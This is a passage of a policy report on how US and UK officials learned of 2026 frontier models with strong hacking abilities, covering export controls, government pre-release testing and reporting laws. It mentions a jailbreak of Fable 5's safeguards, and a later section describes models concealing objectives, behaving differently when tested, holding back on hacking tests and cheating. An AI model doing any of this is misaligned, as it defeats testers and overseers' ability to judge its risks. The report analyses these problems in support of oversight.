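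Owning part of every competitor also raises a competition law problem. American Action Forum points out that US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and fears that government directors with the same goals would act alike in every boardroom. Less competition might make developers more careful, since none would need to rush out a model to avoid losing to a rival. But the bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates competing companies. If one of its directors learned that a training method had produced a dangerous ability, the commission might need legal advice before pressing a rival to stop using the same method.

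## How officials learned of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 in 2026

As far as anyone has reported, the US government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI in the first half of 2026. But both companies chose to tell officials about their new models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before the public could use them.

### What the models could do

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some let an attacker crash a machine or take control of it. Finding such a flaw takes skill, and turning it into a working attack takes more skill. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, an online journal on security law and policy.

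Mythos could do both jobs with little human help. Anthropic announced a version called Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Some analysts suspected a marketing ploy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the security firm AISLE got small, free models to spot several of the flaws Mythos had found. But AISLE's researchers had already picked out the stretch of code that contained each flaw, while Mythos seems to have searched whole programs.

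UK AISI provided better evidence on 13 April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It had built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it thought would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test therefore suggests that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but does not show how it would do against good defences.

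GPT-5.6 came about three months later. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described Sol, the strongest of GPT-5.6's three versions, as "competitive with" Mythos on an important hacking benchmark. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

### How Washington heard about Mythos

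Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a new model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, according to the model's system card, a technical report by Anthropic.

The public learned of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that some early customers were already trying Mythos.

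Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year. This is the earliest dated report of the warnings and appeared 33 days after internal use began. Nobody has published the date of the first briefing. Nolan wrote on 10 April that the warnings had started at least a month before, or by 10 March, but credited this to Axios, whose 29 March story gives no starting date.

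After the April announcement, an Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had briefed senior officials across the government (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, 2026). The official named CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect hospitals, banks and power plants from hackers, and said that telling the government early had been "a priority from the start". Anthropic has an interest in describing its conduct this way, but the Axios report shows that it was warning officials at least nine days before the announcement.

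Anthropic briefed the U.S. government on Claude Mythos while fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Jack Clark, one of its founders, nevertheless told a conference that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is briefing the U.S. government on Claude Mythos* (2026).

The briefings covered what the model could do, which matters most for a warning, but they were less successful at reaching people who could organise a defence. Two weeks after the announcement, CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using it. CISA still had no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The agency had also lost more than a third of its staff in the previous year or so. When CISA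 got the model, about two months after the announcement, the White House had not set clear rules for using it, an official told Defense One (2026).

Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. That month, Vice President JD Vance also held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that Vance feared models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants.

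Other parts of the government waited longer. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

### Britain and the governments left out

Britain was the best informed of the foreign governments. No public source gives the date UK AISI received Mythos Preview, but the institute published its results six days after the model was announced, so it had probably started testing before the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had found the model more capable at hacking than any other it had evaluated. The Bank of England and the Treasury arranged to discuss the danger to the financial system, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

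Most other European authorities seem to have learned of Claude Mythos from the news. Haeck and Clark (2026), in *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model*, reported for Politico that regulators had not been kept informed. Politico contacted eight national cyber agencies. Only Germany's had spoken to Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026).

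On 28 May, 51 days after the announcement, European Commission officials were still trying to find out what Mythos could do. They planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The delay was partly due to the US government. Anthropic maintained that it needed US clearance before giving a foreign government access, and US officials had blocked some of its earlier attempts to add users, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model.

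Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June that it would give Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations. CPO Magazine reported that these included ENISA and others in the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. Ten days after the announcement, a US order cut off the foreign users without notice. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House told it there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

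### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one new model, and Fable 5 has safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards, and none found a method that broadly defeated them.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Bessent, and he did so that day.

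Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so this is the closest either case comes to a warning from a shareholder. But Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing a model that Anthropic had already released, which a customer with no shares could have done. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon learned of it from a board meeting or a contractual right to information. Officials heard of it only because Jassy chose to tell them.

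The next day, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the aim was to take the models offline.

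The letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they were acting on the jailbreak, which they believed gave users dangerous hacking abilities, and the US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Trust was already low. Anthropic had told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the 111 the administration had approved for Mythos, and officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms firm, had ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

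Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it described a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point about rival models in an open letter.

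Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the government has not published its test results. But the models' abilities alone don't explain the controls. On 22 June OpenAI released an updated hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* pointed out that the OpenAI model faced no controls. OpenAI had restricted who could use an earlier preview of the model, which may have reassured officials, but Mythos 5 did not have a wide public release either.

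Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA thought its changes were not good enough and asked for more. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went to the government before it released GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June, and that the White House had previewed the model's abilities. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

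By 25 June, the White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June. It sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave their views.

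The administration's source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. They worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find flaws in software, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. Trump had signed an order on 2 June calling for a voluntary testing process, but agencies hadn't set one up yet. After technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, the White House cleared the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July.

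OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it publicly. It said government approval of customers should not become the long-term default, because such approval keeps the best tools from people who need them. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wide release.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be the White House's AI chief, objected more broadly that the United States was in a race and had chosen to win it by encouraging innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote. Two weeks earlier, when the controls affected Anthropic, Sacks had called the issue serious but easy to resolve, and said that was up to the company.

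The strength of this objection depends on what foreign rivals can do. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If they are right, holding back GPT-5.6 did little to keep such capabilities from a hostile government. It may still have kept a convenient tool from ordinary criminals while the approved partners used the model to look for flaws. The drawbacks were also modest, since general release came 13 days after the preview began.

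### Warning time and repair time

How much warning officials had of Mythos depends on when one judges it could first have caused harm. The dangers of internal use, such as theft, began on 24 February. There is no public evidence that officials had heard of the model by then, so they probably had no warning of those dangers.

The most likely starting date for attacks by outsiders is 9 June, when anyone could use Fable 5 and try to bypass its safeguards. The table shows how much warning officials had if they first heard on 29 March, the date of the Axios report, or on 10 March, the latest date that fits Nolan's account. The first row is hypothetical.

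| When outsiders could first have done harm | Warning from 29 March | Warning from 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone | 9 days | 28 days |
| 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 | 72 days | 91 days |
| 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 | 102 days | 121 days |

Anthropic's decision to hold the model back accounts for 63 of the 72 days in the middle row. The bottom row matters because a warning about one company's model also helps people prepare for its rivals' models.

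Officials knew of GPT-5.6 by 12 June, at least 27 days before its general release. The start date of its internal use isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of that stage officials missed.

By 7 April the developers of OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux operating system had repaired the flaws that Anthropic used as its main examples. The repairs probably took less than the 42 days between the start of internal use and the announcement. Anthropic had given the developers a detailed report, and organisations running the software still had to install the fix.

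Most flaws took longer to fix. When Mythos Preview launched in April, 99 percent of the flaws it had found still needed fixing, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By 2 June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 180 a day since the launch. A security specialist told Axios that equipment such as the devices on cargo ships and phone masts is harder to repair than a laptop (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic thought that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years.

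The 72 days were enough to fix an important flaw in well-maintained software, but not nearly enough to fix everything. The government used the time poorly, since CISA didn't have the model for most of it. Planning around Anthropic's forecast would also have been a mistake, because its staff expected abilities like those of Mythos to become widely available in 6 to 18 months, and GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos 5 on one test only 76 days after the April announcement.

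Officials had no warning of the jailbreak. They heard of it two days after Fable 5 went on sale and limited the damage by getting the model offline the next day.

### If Anthropic had said nothing

The public record supports Anthropic's claim that it told the government voluntarily. The only other known source before the announcement was the leaked blog post, which would have alerted officials on 26 March, 30 days into internal use, even if the company had told them nothing. But the leak happened because Anthropic was preparing to announce the model, and a company that wanted secrecy would not have had such a post to leak.

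Early customers might also have talked, as Jassy later did, but a secretive company does not need to have any. Without them, officials would have had to rely on trends in the models they could test. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. Those estimates would have led officials to expect a model like Mythos fairly soon, but could not have shown that one already existed. Mythos Preview was also substantially better than even the faster trend implied.

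If Anthropic had then released the model normally, attackers would have got it on the same day as officials, leaving no warning time. If it had used the model only internally, officials might not have learned about it until something went wrong. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety tests to the government. The European Commission could not enforce its AI rules until August 2026.

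Being open with officials may also hurt a company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's argument that Anthropic had invited the June order by describing its product as a weapon. A jailbreak report from Amazon set off the order, not Anthropic's own briefings, but another developer could still conclude that saying less is safer. OpenAI evidently didn't, because it kept working with officials after the order against Anthropic.

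Companies can also stop sharing. In a parliamentary debate on 16 June, the British government said that UK AISI had early access to models because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. The decision worried British officials, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

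## Government testing of models before release

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI in the United States has a legal right to see an unreleased model, so both test the models that companies choose to hand over. Anthropic could therefore leave UK AISI out of its September release. Testing lets the two bodies check a developer's claims about its model, which officials can hardly do in a briefing.

### What the companies have agreed to

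The first American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, announced them in a press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and the companies would work with it on ways to measure and reduce the models' dangers.

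A developer that promises to give government testers a model before release could keep that promise by delivering it two days before launch, which would leave the testers almost no time.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore remained in the scheme, which now covered five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models. Some of the companies may have preferred a voluntary agreement to whatever oversight might follow.

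Under the May agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This matters for testing dangerous abilities because if an ordinary commercial model refuses to break into a network, the tester learns about the safeguard but not whether the model could have done it. Someone who stole the model or found a jailbreak might still get it to comply.

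The British arrangement also depends on goodwill, but UK AISI has more money to work with. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that a bigger budget alone might not give it the authority to do its job.

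### What the testers measure

By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI to include "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control or spy on a system.

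*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the kind of information CAISI can give officials. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

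A chart in the online version of NIST (2026) uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4 and solve it about 71 percent of the time. An official can use a comparison like this without knowing anything about AI training.

The GLM-5.2 findings are also relevant to the dispute over whether holding back American models does any good. In June, Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. CAISI's result suggests a gap, since Opus 4.6 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview.

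Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's assessment of the model is dated 8 July, and NIST published the report on 17 July, so anyone who wanted to misuse the model had 31 days to do so before the report came out. Chinese developers have signed no agreement with CAISI, so it can test their models only after release.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order that brought the intelligence agencies into model testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access.

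The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must first consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the test tasks and foreign governments from learning which abilities worry the NSA. It also prevents a developer from working out for itself whether its model is covered. IAPS, a think tank, complained that the order does not say what will determine the threshold or how much of this the public will learn.

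The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. CAISI's own agreements could still cover such a model if its developer had signed one.

Once the framework exists, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. Officials could then learn about a model during training or internal use, long before anyone outside the company has it, but only if the developer asks.

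The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Several accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order's wording can allow earlier access. Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview began on 7 April, 63 days before the public got Fable 5. Under the order, officials could have had access from 8 March, 93 days before the public release and only 12 days into internal use. The 30 days might have started even earlier, since some customers were trying the model in March.

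The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers a week still meets its terms. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release. It also warns that the voluntary terms could be added to government contracts and purchasing rules, which would give companies that sell to the government a strong reason to take part.

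Any access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone on the government's side leaks or steals the model). These conditions should make developers less wary of showing officials their unreleased work.

The order also covers what happens after a warning. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse, which had no equivalent at In-Q-Tel, is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which to repair first.

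### A framework the public cannot read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House said the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 4 August several companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, went to Washington to review what Forlini called the current draft, so it was unclear whether the text they reviewed was final.

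Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

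The last question is especially relevant to Britain because UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release to partners in September. No public evidence connects that decision to the framework.

Outsiders know more about what happened before the framework was final. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 and staggered its release, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases show that developers were willing to hand models over, but they offer little evidence about the 30-day limit or the NSA's threshold because, as far as anyone has reported, neither was in operation yet.

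People disagree about how voluntary any of this is. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Its main evidence is what happened in June. Ten days after the president signed an order ruling out licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a limited launch it did not want, which Sam Altman announced with the words "Bad news".

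In July, CNBC reported that the companies' lists of early partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The official's denial is consistent with the text of the order, though the companies' behavior supports the think tank's argument. The government used export controls against Anthropic, not the June order. It would have had those controls without the order, and any developer deciding whether to hand over a model knows the government could use them again. None of these accounts describes a developer that declined to take part and released a covered model anyway, a case that would show how voluntary participation is. The think tank accepts that the controls on Anthropic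 may have been legitimate. It is more concerned that a president could use secret rules to hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

Pressure of this kind probably leads developers to submit more models for testing. It could also make them less forthcoming earlier in the process, when the order relies on them to ask whether a model is covered. A company that expected an unfavourable answer would have reason to delay asking until shortly before launch.

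### Who sees the results

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. The story named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its findings with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which does not address the reported instruction.

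The report seems essentially correct. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press stated without qualification that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, because NIST published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July. The instruction may have covered only American companies' models, or CAISI may have obtained permission to publish the Chinese one.

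The test results now go mainly to the executive branch. Under the order, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber and science offices help decide which models are covered, and the government shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That section of the order does not require the government to inform Congress, the operators of hospitals and power stations, or allied governments.

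In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October report by The Information. The Information said three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

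The move could make CAISI's warnings more effective, because its findings would reach people who can call a developer's chief executive or ask for export controls. Supporters think it could also bring the unit more prominence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Publishing reports gives some protection against this, because outside experts can compare them with the developer's claims and with their own tests.

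Publishing test results has risks, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help attackers, but testers can leave out the method. UK AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack and how many steps it completed on average, which was enough for a bank or a hospital to judge that it should fix its security flaws faster.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that one of the companies it tests finds it useful.

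### Thirty days on a calendar

An invented example shows how much the date of access matters. Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on day 10, trusted partners get it on day 60, and the public gets it on day 90. The developer gives the government the full 30 days that the order allows, so access begins on day 30. Testers report a dangerous hacking ability on day 40, and defences take 45 days to prepare. They are ready on day

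30 + 10 + 45 = 85.

The report on day 40 gives 50 days of warning before the public release and 20 before the partner release. The response takes 45 days, so it comes on day 85, which is five days before the public release but 25 days after partners got the model and 75 days after internal use began.

The table shows how the result changes with the date of access, if everything else stays the same.

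| Government access begins | Testers report | Defences ready | Compared with partner release (day 60) | Compared with public release (day 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 46, 14 days before partners | Day 56 | Day 101 | 41 days late | 11 days late |
| Day 30, 30 days before partners | Day 40 | Day 85 | 25 days late | 5 days early |
| Day 10, the start of internal use | Day 20 | Day 65 | 5 days late | 25 days early |

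In this example, the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have been too short for the public release. The 90 days in the May draft would have started before internal use began, so in practice the government could have asked for the model as soon as it was usable. Even then, the defences would have come slightly late for the partners.

It may not be so bad if the defences aren't ready when the partners get the model. The government helps to choose the partners, and their purpose is to find and repair flaws, so their access is partly a defence. The danger is that one of them leaks the model or has it stolen. But if the repairs can't start until the partners get the model on day 60, the 45 days run from then and the defences are ready on day 105, more than two weeks after the public release. The Treasury's clearinghouse would be most useful if it could start work on the testers' findings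 on day 40.

Testing on this schedule cannot protect against the dangers of internal use. To have defences ready by day 10, testers would have needed the model 55 days earlier, on day −45, when the developer would probably still have been training it. A model tested then might gain or lose abilities before training ended. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that UK AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. But for a government to act on tests done during training, developers would have to give testers access much earlier than the June order contemplates.

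A company that never releases its model falls outside the order's timetable altogether, because the 30 days count back from a planned release.

### What a test can miss

The example assumes that the testers get the right answer in ten days. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release did not find the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found within two days of the launch. The testers had reported only that they found no general way round the safeguards. They were not necessarily wrong, but their result did not show that no jailbreaks remained.

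Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's prospectus warns that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which makes it harder to trust tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it takes passwords it has no permission to use. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking would look the same to testers as one that always behaves well, so its test result is a poor guide to its behaviour in a company's network.

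A model might also hold back on tests of ability, especially in areas such as hacking or weapons-making, where it might have ethical doubts about the work. Suppose a model could solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks but gives up on 20 of those without saying so. The testers would record a score of 30 and underestimate its ability by two-fifths.

Models can also cheat on tests, for example by finding the answers instead of working them out, which makes them look more capable than they are. CAISI has published research on cheating in tests of AI agents.

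Tests of ability are less exposed to these problems than tests of conduct, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network, though it can pretend to be unable to. Mythos Preview's completion of UK AISI's 32-step attack was solid evidence of danger, whether or not the model suspected it was being tested. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, so testers can warn with more confidence than they can reassure. Testing versions without safeguards removes some refusals, but not necessarily the model's own reluctance.

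Testers can check whether a model is holding back by giving it the same task with two different stated purposes. A large gap between the scores would suggest that it is holding back on one version. This method wouldn't catch a model that held back equally on both.

Extra tests also take time, which is limited if access lasts 30 days at most. In the invented example, a six-day second round would delay the testers' report from day 40 to day 46 and the defences from day 85 to day 91, one day after the public release. Testers could avoid the delay by sending a provisional warning on day 40 and correcting it later, if the officials receiving it were willing to start expensive repairs based on a finding that might be wrong.

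## Laws that require AI companies to report

In the United States and Britain, a developer that expects bad results from government testers can decline to hand over its model. Legislators have tried to limit that choice by requiring companies to report. The reports usually contain much less than a tester would see. They may include only a notice that a model exists, a summary of the company's own tests, or an account of something that has gone wrong.

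### The 2023 federal order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). No model known at the time had reached this compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the legal duty applied.

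Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the work from theft. They also had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Most usefully for a warning, they had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, so a cluster at the threshold would need

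10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days, to train a model at the other threshold. In practice it would take longer, because clusters never run at their theoretical speed.

The order did not set a reporting schedule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that companies report each quarter on any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing such a request can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

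This schedule would have given officials earlier notice than any other method in use. If a company had planned by the end of December to start training a model on 1 June, its notice would have been due on 15 January, 137 days earlier. Officials would have learned only that a large model was coming, but they could have asked for test results later.

Very little is known about what the government received. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel reports from developers, including safety test results. BIS later mentioned a pilot survey it had carried out that year. Neither disclosed which companies replied or what they reported, and the Act generally requires officials to keep such information confidential. No official is known to have acted on one of the reports.

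President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished its rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

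Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

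How early such a summary arrives depends on when in the quarter internal use begins. A summary sent on 31 March 2026 would have reached the state 35 days into Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and a week before the announcement. If internal use had started on 1 April, the next summary would have come at the end of June, long after the announcement. The public does not know whether Anthropic sent a summary about Mythos, because SB 53 exempts these documents from the state's public-records law.

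Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or to law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, as the California Legislature (2025) explains in a committee analysis. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
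- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed, so reports of them don't give advance warning. Only the last kind could include a near miss.

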